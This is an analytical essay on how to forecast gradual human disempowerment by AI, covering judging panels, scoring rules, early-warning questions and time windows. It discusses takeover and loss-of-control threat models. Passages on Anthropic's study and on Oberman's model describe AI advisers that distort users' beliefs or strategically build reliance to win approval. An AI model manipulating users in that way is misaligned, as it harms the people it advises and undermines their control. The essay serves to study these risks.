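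Judges can also work with detailed criteria. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a large group of experts and forecasters, every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's estimates of the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists. The institute's definition required a commercial system that outperforms even very good professionals at 90% or more of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. Someone who holds both views gives a 40% probability that the panel will agree by 2050.

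### The displacement question

In the 2023 study of sceptics and concerned participants, Rosenberg and colleagues asked a question about power that relied on judgement. Participants were asked by what year, if ever, they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". AI would also need an advantage in power over people as large as the one people held over other species in 2023.

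The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never", which suggests they thought displacement less likely than not.

The two groups largely agreed about what AI would be able to do. Both gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the sceptics expected a long delay between AI gaining these abilities and gaining power. They argued that many important tasks would still need people, that physical skills would take longer to develop than cognitive ones, and that AI might remain a tool. Their median probability that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without coming into wide use was 20.4%, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

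The concerned group also seems to see displacement and disaster as different outcomes. Its median probability of extinction, the loss of half the population or very low life satisfaction by 2100 was 35%. Someone who held that view and also expected displacement by 2045, giving it at least a 50% chance, would have to give at least 15% to futures in which AI displaces humans and none of those disasters happens this century.

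The two parts of the statement set very different thresholds. AI might count as the "primary force" once humans have less than half of all control, which happens just after 2050 in the invented history. The comparison with other species implies that people must lose almost everything, because other species own no property, hold no office and can't object to human plans. People who still had 10% of control in 2080 would be better off than that. The threshold also depends on which species the participants had in mind, since farmers decide when cattle eat, breed and die, while rats survive despite human efforts to get rid of them. Participants had to settle these points for themselves, because each was estimating when they would agree with the statement. The median sceptic's estimate was more than four centuries after the study.

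Greenblatt found the answers hard to interpret for other reasons. He asked whether displacement included humans who defer to AI advisers that really represent their interests, humans who slowly enhance themselves until they become AIs, and humans who carefully choose AI successors to control their resources. The researchers conceded that their wording allowed for good kinds of displacement and was unclear about humans merging with AI. They still thought that a gap of four centuries showed that the two groups expected very different futures. That seems fair, although some of the gap may come from different readings of the question.

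One of Greenblatt's alternatives was to ask when AI would be as far ahead of present-day humans in intelligence and ability as those humans are of field mice. This avoids the problem of advisers and successors, but the researchers replied that it doesn't directly address takeover, since a very capable AI could still be under human control.

For a question about power itself, his two conditions were that the AIs in control could easily harm humans, and that people either had not chosen them as successors or would later regret the choice. The first condition concerns what AIs could do, so it can be met even when people live comfortably but have no power. But it fits a takeover better than a gradual process. If thousands of separate AI systems each run one company or ministry, perhaps none of them could harm humanity on its own, even if people have no say over any of them. Judges would need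 to know whether to consider what the systems could do together.

### Handovers that people want

Greenblatt's condition about regret leaves out handovers that people choose and remain glad about. Some participants in the 2023 study told Rosenberg and colleagues that they didn't necessarily see displacement as bad. Excluding welcome handovers makes sense if a forecast is supposed to measure a danger. Someone who hires a fund manager has used their power over their savings, and a society that deliberately appointed wise successors could say it had used its power too. If such cases count, a forecaster who gives 50% might be hopeful or alarmed, and a government wouldn't know whether to try to prevent the outcome.

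The best reason to count voluntary handovers is that the gradual disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe consists largely of them. A narrower rule could exclude only cases in which people knowingly chose to give up control as a whole, but judges would then need to know whose choice matters, since a government might choose for its citizens, or one generation for all later ones. Approval afterwards isn't reliable evidence, since people who grew up under AI rule may approve of it only because AI shaped their culture.

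Suppose a forecaster gives displacement by 2100 a probability of 50%. This consists of 12% for handovers that people choose and later welcome, 8% for those they choose and later regret, 10% for those nobody chooses but people later welcome, and 20% for those nobody chooses and people later regret.

| Handovers that count | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|
| All of them | 50% |
| Those that nobody chose, and those that people chose but regret | 38% |
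| Only those that nobody chose | 30% |
| Only those that people regret | 28% |

Greenblatt's condition about regret corresponds to the second row. The same beliefs about the future produce estimates from 28% to 50%, so it is better to treat displacement as a neutral fact about who has power and to forecast separately how much of it people would choose or welcome.

### Resolution councils

On a few questions, Metaculus appoints a resolution council, a person or group with the authority to decide the answer. It uses councils for questions that could be among the most important 1% on the site, and may replace a member who is unavailable. Under its guidelines, Metaculus normally rejects any question that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, so a question about who controls civilisation would need a council.

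Without a council, forecasts on many such questions would never be scored. Metaculus calls a question ambiguous if the facts are too uncertain and annuls it if events overturn a key assumption. It doesn't score forecasts in either case. With a gradual process, this would tend to exclude cases in which people had lost some but not all control.

Councils can estimate quantities as well as judge whether something has happened. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, includes many questions that resolve to a council's best estimate. One is about the percentage of GDP that will go to salaries in years up to 2100. Another is about how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models, a figure it will probably not reveal.

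The same list describes a limit of this approach, using the question of how much risk of extinction or permanent AI takeover would come from the first training runs at least ten times the size of GPT-4's. A council could give an answer, but its members wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters, which partly defeats the purpose. Similarly, a council in 2100 could judge whether people had lost power by looking back at who had made the important decisions, but it would still have to guess whether they could ever regain control.

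People also have to accept the judges. One question in the 2023 study asked whether experts chosen by the concerned group would decide that a workable theoretical solution to aligning AI existed by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues report that a "yes" would cut the median concerned participant's probability of existential catastrophe from 25% to 2%, but would not change the median sceptic's forecast. One remedy is to let each side appoint half the judges and require a two-thirds majority for a "yes", so at least a third of each side's judges would have to agree.

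A fair council could still miss a loss of control. Its members might depend on AI for their information, or be so used to having little influence that they no longer notice it. Suppose a forecaster gives a loss of control a 30% probability, and thinks a council would recognise it half the time if it had happened and wrongly report it 5% of the time if it hadn't. The probability that the council will say "yes" is then 15% from correct reports plus 3.5% from false ones, or 18.5%. Written examples from today, such as a description of the two countries with the same labour share, could help keep the judges' standards steady.

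The council must also still exist when it is needed to vote. LEAP's members may need to vote on the question about AGI as late as 2099, but according to *Introducing LEAP*, the monthly surveys are due to continue only until 2028.

### Averaging over thresholds

Judges may agree about the facts but disagree about how much control people must lose. A forecaster can allow for this by giving a separate probability for each threshold, then weighting it by the share of judges likely to use that threshold. Suppose that everyone can measure the human share of control, and a forecaster expects the following:

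| Threshold for the human share of control | Probability that the share falls below it by 2100 | Share of judges who use it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.2 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.3 |

The weighted average is

0.2 × 40% + 0.5 × 25% + 0.3 × 10% = 23.5%.

The 23.5% figure is the probability that a judge picked at random will say that humans are disempowered. It is based on the assumption that judges' standards don't depend on what happens. If people get used to having less control as they lose it, more judges will use the 10% threshold in the futures where the loss is greatest, and the figure will be too high.

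Another forecaster might expect the same future but give the three thresholds weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This forecaster's average would be 32.5%. The two averages differ by nine percentage points only because the forecasters define "disempowered" differently, but a reader who saw only the averages would think that they disagreed about AI. Forecasters who use this method should therefore publish the separate probabilities too.

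### Scoring against the share of judges who say yes

Most panels would decide by majority vote. If 51 of 100 judges said "yes", the result would be the same as if all of them had, and two judges could reverse it by changing their minds. Fractional resolution avoids this by using the share of judges who say "yes" as the result. If 51% do, forecasters are scored against 0.51 instead of 1.

With the forecaster's probabilities and the first set of weights, there are four possible results:

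| Lowest human share of control by 2100 | Probability | Judges who say "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 60% | 0% |
| From 25% to just under 50% | 15% | 20% |
| From 10% to just under 25% | 15% | 70% |
| Below 10% | 10% | 100% |

On average, 23.5% of judges will say "yes", the same figure as before. Squared error, the basis of the Brier score, rewards the forecaster for reporting exactly this number. If *F* is the fraction of judges who say "yes" and *q* is the forecast, the expected penalty is

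E[(*q* − *F*)<sup>2</sup>] = Var(*F*) + (*q* − E[*F*])<sup>2</sup>,

where E means the expected value. Var(*F*), the variance, measures how widely the fraction varies across possible futures, and the forecaster can't reduce it by changing *q*. The last term is zero when *q* equals the expected fraction. A forecast of 23.5% therefore has the lowest expected penalty, about 0.124, while a forecast of 10% has an expected penalty of about 0.143.

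A penalty based on absolute error, the distance between *q* and *F*, would instead reward reporting the median. There is a 60% chance that no judge will say "yes", so the median is zero. The forecaster would do best to report 0% despite believing that humans have a 40% chance of losing more than half of their control.

The expected fraction also differs from the probability that most judges will say "yes". In this example the two are close, at 23.5% and 25%, but they can differ widely. Suppose one forecaster thinks it equally likely that all the judges or none of them will say "yes", and another is certain that exactly half will. Both should report 50% under fractional resolution, but the first thinks a majority has a 50% chance of saying "yes", while the second thinks it has no chance.

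The Forecasting Research Institute mixed up these quantities in its survey. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each as the best match for reality in 2030. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it after readers objected. One reader pointed out that a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote doesn't necessarily have a 55% chance of winning.

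In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the forum writer titotal gives an example with a panel of 57. A forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% probability. If it happens, 49 members will say so, and if it doesn't, 11 will say so anyway. The best answer under squared error is about 20 members, or 35% of the panel. Under absolute error it is 11 members, or about 19%. Neither percentage matches the forecaster's 23%, and titotal doubts that many people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster who took part admitted to misreading the question.

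The institute defended its approach by arguing that it can score a forecast of the panel's vote, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. titotal accepts this but recommends also asking people directly for the probability of rapid progress. Forecasters of gradual disempowerment could likewise give one probability that humans will lose control and another that most judges will say this has happened. Someone who answered 30% to the first and 10% to the second would be predicting that, if humans do lose control, the judges will probably fail to notice.

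## Forecasting early signs in place of the final outcome

A panel's verdict in 2100 will come too late for today's forecasters to learn from it. Questions about early signs resolve much sooner. For example, Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects forecasts of US employment in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Forecasters can find out within a few years how well they did, and governments may still have time to act.

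A good early sign should also change the forecaster's estimate of the final outcome. If a forecaster would put the probability of a permanent loss of control at 20% whatever happened to employment by 2030, they would learn nothing about that risk from the employment figures.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a way of finding useful early signs. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person first gave a probability for the final outcome, which was extinction rather than disempowerment. The study defined extinction as a human population below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause.

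The interviewer then asked for an event that could happen by about 2030, was at least 10% likely, and would greatly raise the interviewee's probability of extinction. The interviewee assumed that the event had happened, gave a new probability, and looked for a further sign a decade or two later. The answers form a conditional tree, which branches according to whether each event happens.

A separate team turned the experts' ideas into 75 questions with resolution criteria. After a quick first round, it put 13 questions into a longer survey. Eight superforecasters, all participants in the institute's 2023 study of disagreement about AI risk, answered all 13. Eleven concerned experts each answered three or six, chosen at random.

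### How much an answer is worth

Call the final outcome *U* and the early sign *c*. A forecaster gives the probability of each, and the probability of *U* if *c* happens, written *P*(*U*|*c*). The probability of *U* if *c* doesn't happen follows from these:

*P*(*U*|not *c*) = [*P*(*U*) − *P*(*c*) × *P*(*U*|*c*)] / [1 − *P*(*c*)].

The value of information measures how far the forecaster expects the answer to move their estimate of *U*. McCaslin and colleagues measure a move from probability *p* to probability *q* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

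*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)].

The value of information is the average of *D* over the two possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. Dividing it by the value of learning *U* itself gives a percentage of the maximum. Suppose a forecaster gives a permanent loss of control a 10% probability and considers two possible signs:

| | Fairly likely sign | Rare sign |
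|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sign | 20% | 1% |
| Probability of losing control if it appears | 30% | 50% |
| Probability of losing control if it doesn't | 5% | 9.6% |
| Value of information | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| Percentage of the maximum | 13.6% | 1.6% |

The rare sign would be more alarming, but it will probably not appear, and its absence would teach the forecaster almost nothing.

By this measure, superforecasters found the interview questions for 2030 nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold, a site where people bet on forecasts. But answers available soon may not be very informative. The experts rated the 2030 questions at 0.63% of the maximum on average, compared with 5.9% for questions about 2040 to 2070.

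### Administrative disempowerment before 2030

Both groups gave the highest average rating among the 2030 questions to one on "administrative disempowerment". It resolves as "yes" if at least one of these things happens in any country by 2030:

- AI systems keep at least 1% of the population from all or a significant part of their money for a year or more, or keep domestic account holders from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for as long.
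- In a liberal democracy, AI systems stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, either by preventing them from voting or by throwing out their votes.
- AI systems restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months, for example by banning them from flights or revoking their passports.
- AI systems restrict more than 10% of the population's access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for at least three months.
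- AI systems legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for at least a year.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Number who answered | 5 | 8 |
| Average probability of the event | 37% | 16% |
| Group's average probability of extinction by 2100 | 17% | 0.25% |
| Average change in that probability if the event happens | 1.9 times | 13.4 times |
| Average percentage of the maximum value of information | 1.26% | 3.55% |

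A factor of 1.9 would raise the experts' average probability of extinction from 17% to about 32%. The superforecasters' larger factor comes almost entirely from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% probability but would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. On average, the other seven would hardly change their estimates. Without that one person, the superforecasters' average percentage of the maximum would be about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between individual questions, so the top ranking is weak evidence that this sign is especially informative.

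Seven of the superforecasters later considered the event together with three others, one of which was an AI disaster that killed more than a million people and led to no effective response. Their average probability of extinction was 0.94%, which would rise to about 10% if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did. The 0.94% was well above the main survey's 0.25%, mostly because two people had changed their minds in the meantime.

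The criteria can be met without any loss of human control. In 2019/2020, UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts over possible financial crime, equal to about 1.2% of the population. Some people have several accounts, and many freezes may have lasted less than a year, but a similar campaign that used AI to pick the accounts could come close to the first threshold. A government that used AI to censor the internet for a tenth of its citizens would meet the fourth, even though its officials would still be in charge. A commenter on Manifold thought the criteria were "pretty far away" from what most people would understand by the term. To the commenter, it suggested AI taking over a national government.

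Gradual disempowerment could also begin without meeting any of the criteria. David Duvenaud told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that the short run probably looks very good for the average person, because goods and services become cheaper and better. He thinks this comfortable period might last a long time. If so, the early phase couldn't be detected by asking whether people have lost their money, votes or freedom of movement.

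### What the public forecasts add

In August 2024, the institute invited the public to forecast the same question as part of a series introduced in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). In January 2025, the Metaculus forecast was 7.9%, with a range of 3% to 23%, from 16 forecasters. The Manifold forecast was 34% from five traders in March 2025, and it was the same in December. With so few people involved, neither number is a good guide to what informed forecasters believe.

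Another Manifold market gives the probability of extinction under different conditions. In May 2026 it showed 34% if administrative disempowerment happens before 2030 and 8% if it doesn't. Only two people had traded, and the market's estimates are hard to reconcile. It showed 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 and 13% if they don't, which implies an overall probability of at least 13%. It also showed 13% if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 and 5% if it doesn't, which implies at most 13%. Both pairs can hold only if the shutdown is certain not to happen and the revenue growth is certain to happen. On Metaculus, a separate question by lbiii put extinction at 2% in October 2025, with 76 forecasters.

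### When a warning lowers the risk

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was surprised that experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely with a warning as without one. A warning would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting. The reader added that the most dangerous AI systems would probably be good at not giving any warning.

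How governments respond to an early sign could determine whether it raises or lowers the estimate. Suppose a forecaster starts at 17% and, after a warning, would move to 40% if governments respond weakly or 10% if they respond strongly. If the two responses are equally likely, the warning raises the estimate to 25%. If a strong response has an 80% probability, the warning lowers it to 16%. The expert who suggested administrative disempowerment had specified an insufficient response, such as "security theater", but the final criteria left this out. Jedlička's complaint that gradual scenarios leave out people's resistance therefore applies to early signs too.

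### Disempowerment in conversations with AI

How people use AI today might also provide early signs. In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and two outside institutions published *Who's in Charge?*, the study of individual users. Two of its four authors also worked on the original paper on gradual disempowerment. The study defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

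Its example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. The AI might also pressure them into putting economic needs above the environment, or write a public comment for them that misrepresents their view.

The researchers could rarely tell a person's real values from a transcript, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They took about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated each type of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic would be mild, while confirming a delusion about a government plot would be severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of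 ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a rating of "mild" passes even if a person would say "moderate".

| What the researchers counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
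| Signs of actual distortion of beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs of actual distortion of actions | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |

If there were 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% of them would be 76,000. The figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because people who regret following an AI's advice may never tell the AI.

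The trend comes from a different set of conversations, ones that users sent feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential appears to have risen, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of people who send feedback may have changed. Users also gave the conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so user satisfaction is a poor warning sign.

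### From individuals to society

A steep rise in these rates wouldn't establish that people had lost control of society. By the study's definition, a prisoner can be situationally empowered if they understand their position and act on their own values. A whole population could likewise know that it had no influence over its government and still count as situationally empowered.

The effect on society also depends on whether individual distortions shift outcomes in the same direction. Suppose AI leads 2% of voters to vote against their own values. If half of them switch from party A to party B and half from B to A, the result stays the same. If they all switch from A to B, party A's lead shrinks by four percentage points. The rate of individual disempowerment is 2% in both cases.

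*Who's in Charge?* suggests that effects on individuals could spread to society through work. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' output reflects human values less well. This is plausible, but the study's figures are weak evidence for it, because the rates were highest in conversations about private life and low in software development.

Protecting individuals may not be enough either. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, by a co-author of the original paper, argues that giving everyone a faithful AI delegate would help but would not fully solve the problem, partly because such proposals tend to ignore where people's preferences come from.

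### An index for one person

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, proposes a formal index for one person with one AI adviser. Let ε be the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round it becomes

ε<sub>new</sub> = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If ε is 20%, η is 0.1 and δ is 0.02, reliance rises to 27.6% in the next round and eventually levels off at about 83%.

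The index is the value the person could have achieved alone, judged by their original goals, minus the value they can expect with the adviser. If they could have scored 80 alone and now expect 65, the index is 15. With a helpful adviser they might expect 90, making the index −10. Oberman therefore also considers the value the person can guarantee whatever the adviser says. This guaranteed value falls or stays the same as reliance grows, even if the advice is good.

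Oberman's idea of disempowerment differs from Anthropic's. *Who's in Charge?* says that losing the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining satellite navigation doesn't disempower anyone. For Oberman, a driver who follows an assistant's directions for a year and can no longer reconstruct the route has lost something, even though their goals are unchanged. Anthropic's approach is about whether people's beliefs and actions are distorted, while Oberman's is about what people could still do if the advice turned bad. Oberman's is closer to the concern about permanence, but it assumes that people's goals stay fixed, so it leaves out the distorted value judgments that Anthropic's study covers.

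Oberman's model also suggests that short tests can miss an adviser's tendency to build reliance. In one example, the best strategy for an adviser that seeks approval includes building reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15. Anthropic's researchers had to analyse each conversation separately for privacy reasons, so they couldn't follow a person's reliance from one conversation to the next.

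### Cultural measures

Kulveit and colleagues propose society-wide measures of culture. These include the share of widely consumed content created mainly by AI, how common and deep people's relationships with AI are, and changes in how culture is passed on. They also recommend research on AI systems' cultural leanings and ability to persuade people.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. If so, cultural measures might give the earliest warning. *Memetic Capture* says recommendation algorithms on social media have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but it cites only one work for this, from 2014.

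Those algorithms also show why AI's share of content can mislead. People wrote nearly all the posts on early social media, so AI's share was close to zero even though the algorithms chose what users saw. Krueger's objection that adoption measures mix empowering and disempowering uses of AI also applies to this measure.

Combining measures into a single index would require weighting them. Suppose human influence falls by 30 points in culture and rises by 10 in politics. With equal weights, the index falls by 10 points, but if politics counts three times as much as culture, the index doesn't change.

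### The missing link

A forecaster can turn the probability of an early sign into a probability of the final outcome only by knowing how the two are connected. Suppose two forecasters both give a sign a 30% probability and put loss of control at 10% if the sign doesn't appear. If it does appear, one puts loss of control at 60% and the other at 12%. Their overall probabilities are 25% and about 11%. When the sign appears, they get the same Brier score on it, but their estimates of the final outcome are now 48 percentage points apart instead of 14. A good record of predicting early signs is therefore no evidence that a forecaster is right about how those signs are connected to the final outcome.

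McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking their participants again once the 2030 questions have resolved, to see whether they change their estimates as they said they would. This would test how well people predict their own reactions, but not whether those reactions are justified. The institute has also tried conditional trees on baseball games, where the outcome is known quickly. Success there would be encouraging for the method, but it wouldn't show how frozen bank accounts relate to a loss of human control.

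Fujimoto and Benz suggest that, once the concept is clearer, long-running studies or methods like time-series forecasting might detect disempowerment before the worst effects occur. But researchers can't estimate how well a trend predicts an undefined outcome, and even with a definition they would have no past cases to learn from.

An early sign is more useful if the final outcome can't happen without it, because the outcome can then be no more probable than the sign. For example, the US labour share can't fall below 10% by 2100 without also falling below 40% by then. Someone who gives a 35% probability to a fall below 40% can't consistently give a higher probability to a fall below 10%. This limit doesn't apply if the sign has an earlier deadline than the outcome. The labour share could stay above 40% until 2030 and fall below 10% decades later, so a low probability of falling below 40%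 by 2030 doesn't limit the probability of falling below 10% by 2100.

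## How the time window changes the estimate

The closing date affects the estimate for the final outcome as much as the estimate for early signs, and it matters more for a slow process than for a sudden one.

### Three closing dates

In the invented history, humans lose half of their control in 2050 and nine-tenths of it by 2080. The closing date determines which outcomes count:

| Outcome definition | By the end of 2055 | By the end of 2100 | By the end of 2150 |
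|---|---|---|---|
| Humans have lost half of their control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humans can no longer regain control | No | Yes | Yes |
| Humans have lost nine-tenths of their control | No | Yes | Yes |
| The human population has begun to collapse | No | No | Yes |

If AI systems instead seize all control in 2045 and the population collapses within months, every outcome in the table occurs in 2045. The answer is then "yes" for each one under all three windows. The closing date would matter only if it fell close to 2045.

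Extending the time window raises the estimate more for a slow loss of control than for a sudden one, even when the dates are uncertain. Suppose powerful AI is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2031 to 2130, and humans are certain to lose control eventually once it arrives. If they lose it in the year of arrival, the probability of a loss is 70% by the end of 2100 and 100% by the end of 2150. If they lose it 60 years after arrival, the probabilities are 10% and 60%. Moving the end of the window from 2100 to 2150 therefore multiplies the estimate by about 1.4 for the sudden loss and by six for the slow one.

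Forecasters don't know how long the process would take, either. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* models institutions that lose some of their ability to challenge AI decisions each year, through delegation and lack of practice. If those two causes produce yearly losses of 8% and 9% respectively, recovery becomes impossible after 15 to 20 years. With losses of 3% and 2%, this takes 40 to 50 years, and with 15% for each, it takes 8 to 12. If the process began in 2040, a window closing in 2070 would include the two faster cases and exclude the slowest.

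In the model's equation, this ability can fall or stay the same but never grow, so the conclusion that people eventually pass a point of no return is close to an assumption. The model is more useful for illustrating how much the date can change across plausible rates of decline.

### A constant yearly risk

A simple way to convert an estimate from one window to another is to assume that the risk is the same every year. If the yearly risk is *r*, the probability that the outcome occurs within *n* years is

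1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Any constant annual risk, however small, becomes a near-certainty over a long enough window. At 0.5% a year, the cumulative probability is about 31% over 73 years, roughly the time left until 2100, and more than 99% over 1,000 years.

This assumption suits an event such as the decay of a radioactive atom, which is no more or less likely after a year without it. Gradual disempowerment is different because each year starts from where the last one ended. In the invented history, the human share of control has almost no chance of falling below 10% in 2031, when it is still close to 100%. By 2079 it is just above 10% and very likely to fall below that level the following year.

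The risk could also decline over time if societies learn to live with powerful AI and still govern themselves. And some of the uncertainty may be about whether competition will ever push people out, which a longer window doesn't change. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it does push people out, with a yearly risk of 2%, and a 60% chance that it never will. The probability over 73 years is again about 31%, but over 1,000 years it is 40% instead of 99%. Since both views give about the same probability for 2100, a forecast for that year can't be used to distinguish between them.

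### Forecasts for the next thousand years

The 2023 study of sceptics and people concerned about AI included a survey with a much longer window. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about six outcomes, any one of which would count:

- Humans use powerful AI to cause extinction deliberately.
- Powerful AI causes extinction intentionally.
- Powerful AI causes extinction without anyone intending it, for example through accidents or side effects.
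- AI, or people using it, reduces the population to less than half its 2023 level without causing extinction.
- Life satisfaction falls below 4 out of 10 in the median country, mainly because people use AI to do great harm, for example by creating a global surveillance state.
- Life satisfaction falls that low mainly because of AI itself, through misalignment, accidents or "decentralized effects on society".

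The last of these comes closest to gradual disempowerment, although it requires people to be miserable as well as powerless. The sceptics gave it a higher median probability by 2100 (2.5%) than the concerned group did (1%).

For at least one of the six within 1,000 years, the study reports medians of 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. This is far closer than the two groups came on extinction or collapse by 2100. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) introduced the work with the idea that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. But both the outcome and the window had changed, and an appendix to the study makes it possible to look at them separately:

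| At least one of the six outcomes | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of them within 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

With the 2100 deadline unchanged, widening the outcome from extinction or collapse to this set raises the sceptics' median from 0.12% to 7.6% and the concerned group's from 20% to 35%. Extending the window to 1,000 years then raises the medians to 30% and 40%. For the sceptics, the wider outcome multiplies the estimate by about 63 and the longer window by about four, but the longer window adds more percentage points, about 22 compared with 7.5.

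The gap between the groups also depends on how it is measured. As a ratio, it shrinks mainly when the outcome is broadened. In percentage points, broadening the outcome increases the gap from 20 to 27, and only extending the window by nine centuries reduces it to 10. Much of the apparent agreement therefore comes from the longer window.

The separation is incomplete because the survey didn't ask about extinction or collapse within 1,000 years. The medians are also rough. The sceptics' four figures add up to 109.6%, which can happen because the median for each question may come from a different person. The reported 30% comes from subtracting their 70% for "none" from 100%. Adding their figures for the three periods instead gives 39.6%, almost the same as the concerned group's 39%.

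By either calculation, the groups put the danger at different times. The concerned group places about nine-tenths of its total before 2100, while the sceptics place about four-fifths of theirs after it. One sceptic said their view would differ substantially for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because superintelligent AI would take longer to arrive, then longer to become misaligned, and longer still to kill everyone.

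Neither group's estimates fit a constant annual risk. The sceptics' 7.6% by 2100 corresponds to about 0.1% a year, which would give 64% over 1,000 years, more than twice their estimate for that period. At a constant rate, the concerned group's 35% would grow to over 99%.

Participants in the institute's 2022 tournament estimated the probability of the same outcome, extinction, over two time windows, which provides a partial check. Hadshar, a co-author of the 2023 study, reports their estimates assuming artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Superforecasters' median probability rose from 1% by 2100 to 3% by 2200, while experts' rose only from 6% to 7%. Again, the extra century raised the less worried group's estimate proportionally much more.

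### Calendar, conditional and open windows

A calendar window ends on a fixed date, such as the end of 2100. A conditional window ends a set number of years after powerful AI arrives; the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for instance, has used ten years. An open window has no end date.

A calendar forecast depends on when powerful AI will arrive and how quickly people will lose control after that. Suppose a forecaster is sure that powerful AI will arrive and puts the probability of a permanent loss of control at 10% within 20 years of the AI's arrival, 30% within 50 years, 40% within 70 years and 45% ever.

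| Year powerful AI arrives | Loss by 2100 | Loss within 50 years of arrival | Loss at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2080 | 10% | 30% | 45% |
| 2050 | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| 2030 | 40% | 30% | 45% |

If news from AI laboratories moves the expected arrival from 2050 to 2030, the calendar estimate rises by ten percentage points, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about whether people can keep control. The conditional estimate stays at 30% unless an earlier arrival would affect what happens next, for example by leaving governments less time to prepare.

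Conditional windows also have drawbacks. Someone has to decide when powerful AI has arrived, and if it never does, the forecast can't be scored. The window may also start too late for gradual disempowerment, since weaker systems could already have taken over much of the work. And a condition with a deadline still leaves the length of the window variable. In Hadshar's figures for extinction by 2100, the window would be 65 years if powerful AI arrived in 2035 but 31 years if it arrived in 2069.

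Surveys of AI researchers have often set no time limit. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 1,321 researchers gave the probability that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their mean answer was 16.2% and their median was 5%. Another 655, chosen at random, answered the same question with the words "within the next 100 years" added. Their mean was 14.4% and their median was also 5%.

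A difference this small could be due to chance. Perhaps most researchers thought the danger would come within a century if at all, or perhaps they paid little attention to the added words and gave a general impression of how worried they were. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and according to its report, changes in wording had large effects on other questions.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' expected date for human-level AI moved 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on how the question was phrased. The mean answer to the question with no time limit rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the median stayed at 5%. An estimate with no time limit should stay about the same if only the expected timing changes. But the 2022 survey had no version with a 100-year limit, so nobody can check whether an estimate with that limit would have risen.

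Surveys still use the open question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event, the audience's median answer to an adapted version was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference from the researchers' 5%. But some people may also have been thinking of their own lifetimes and others of the whole future, and we can't tell which from their answers.

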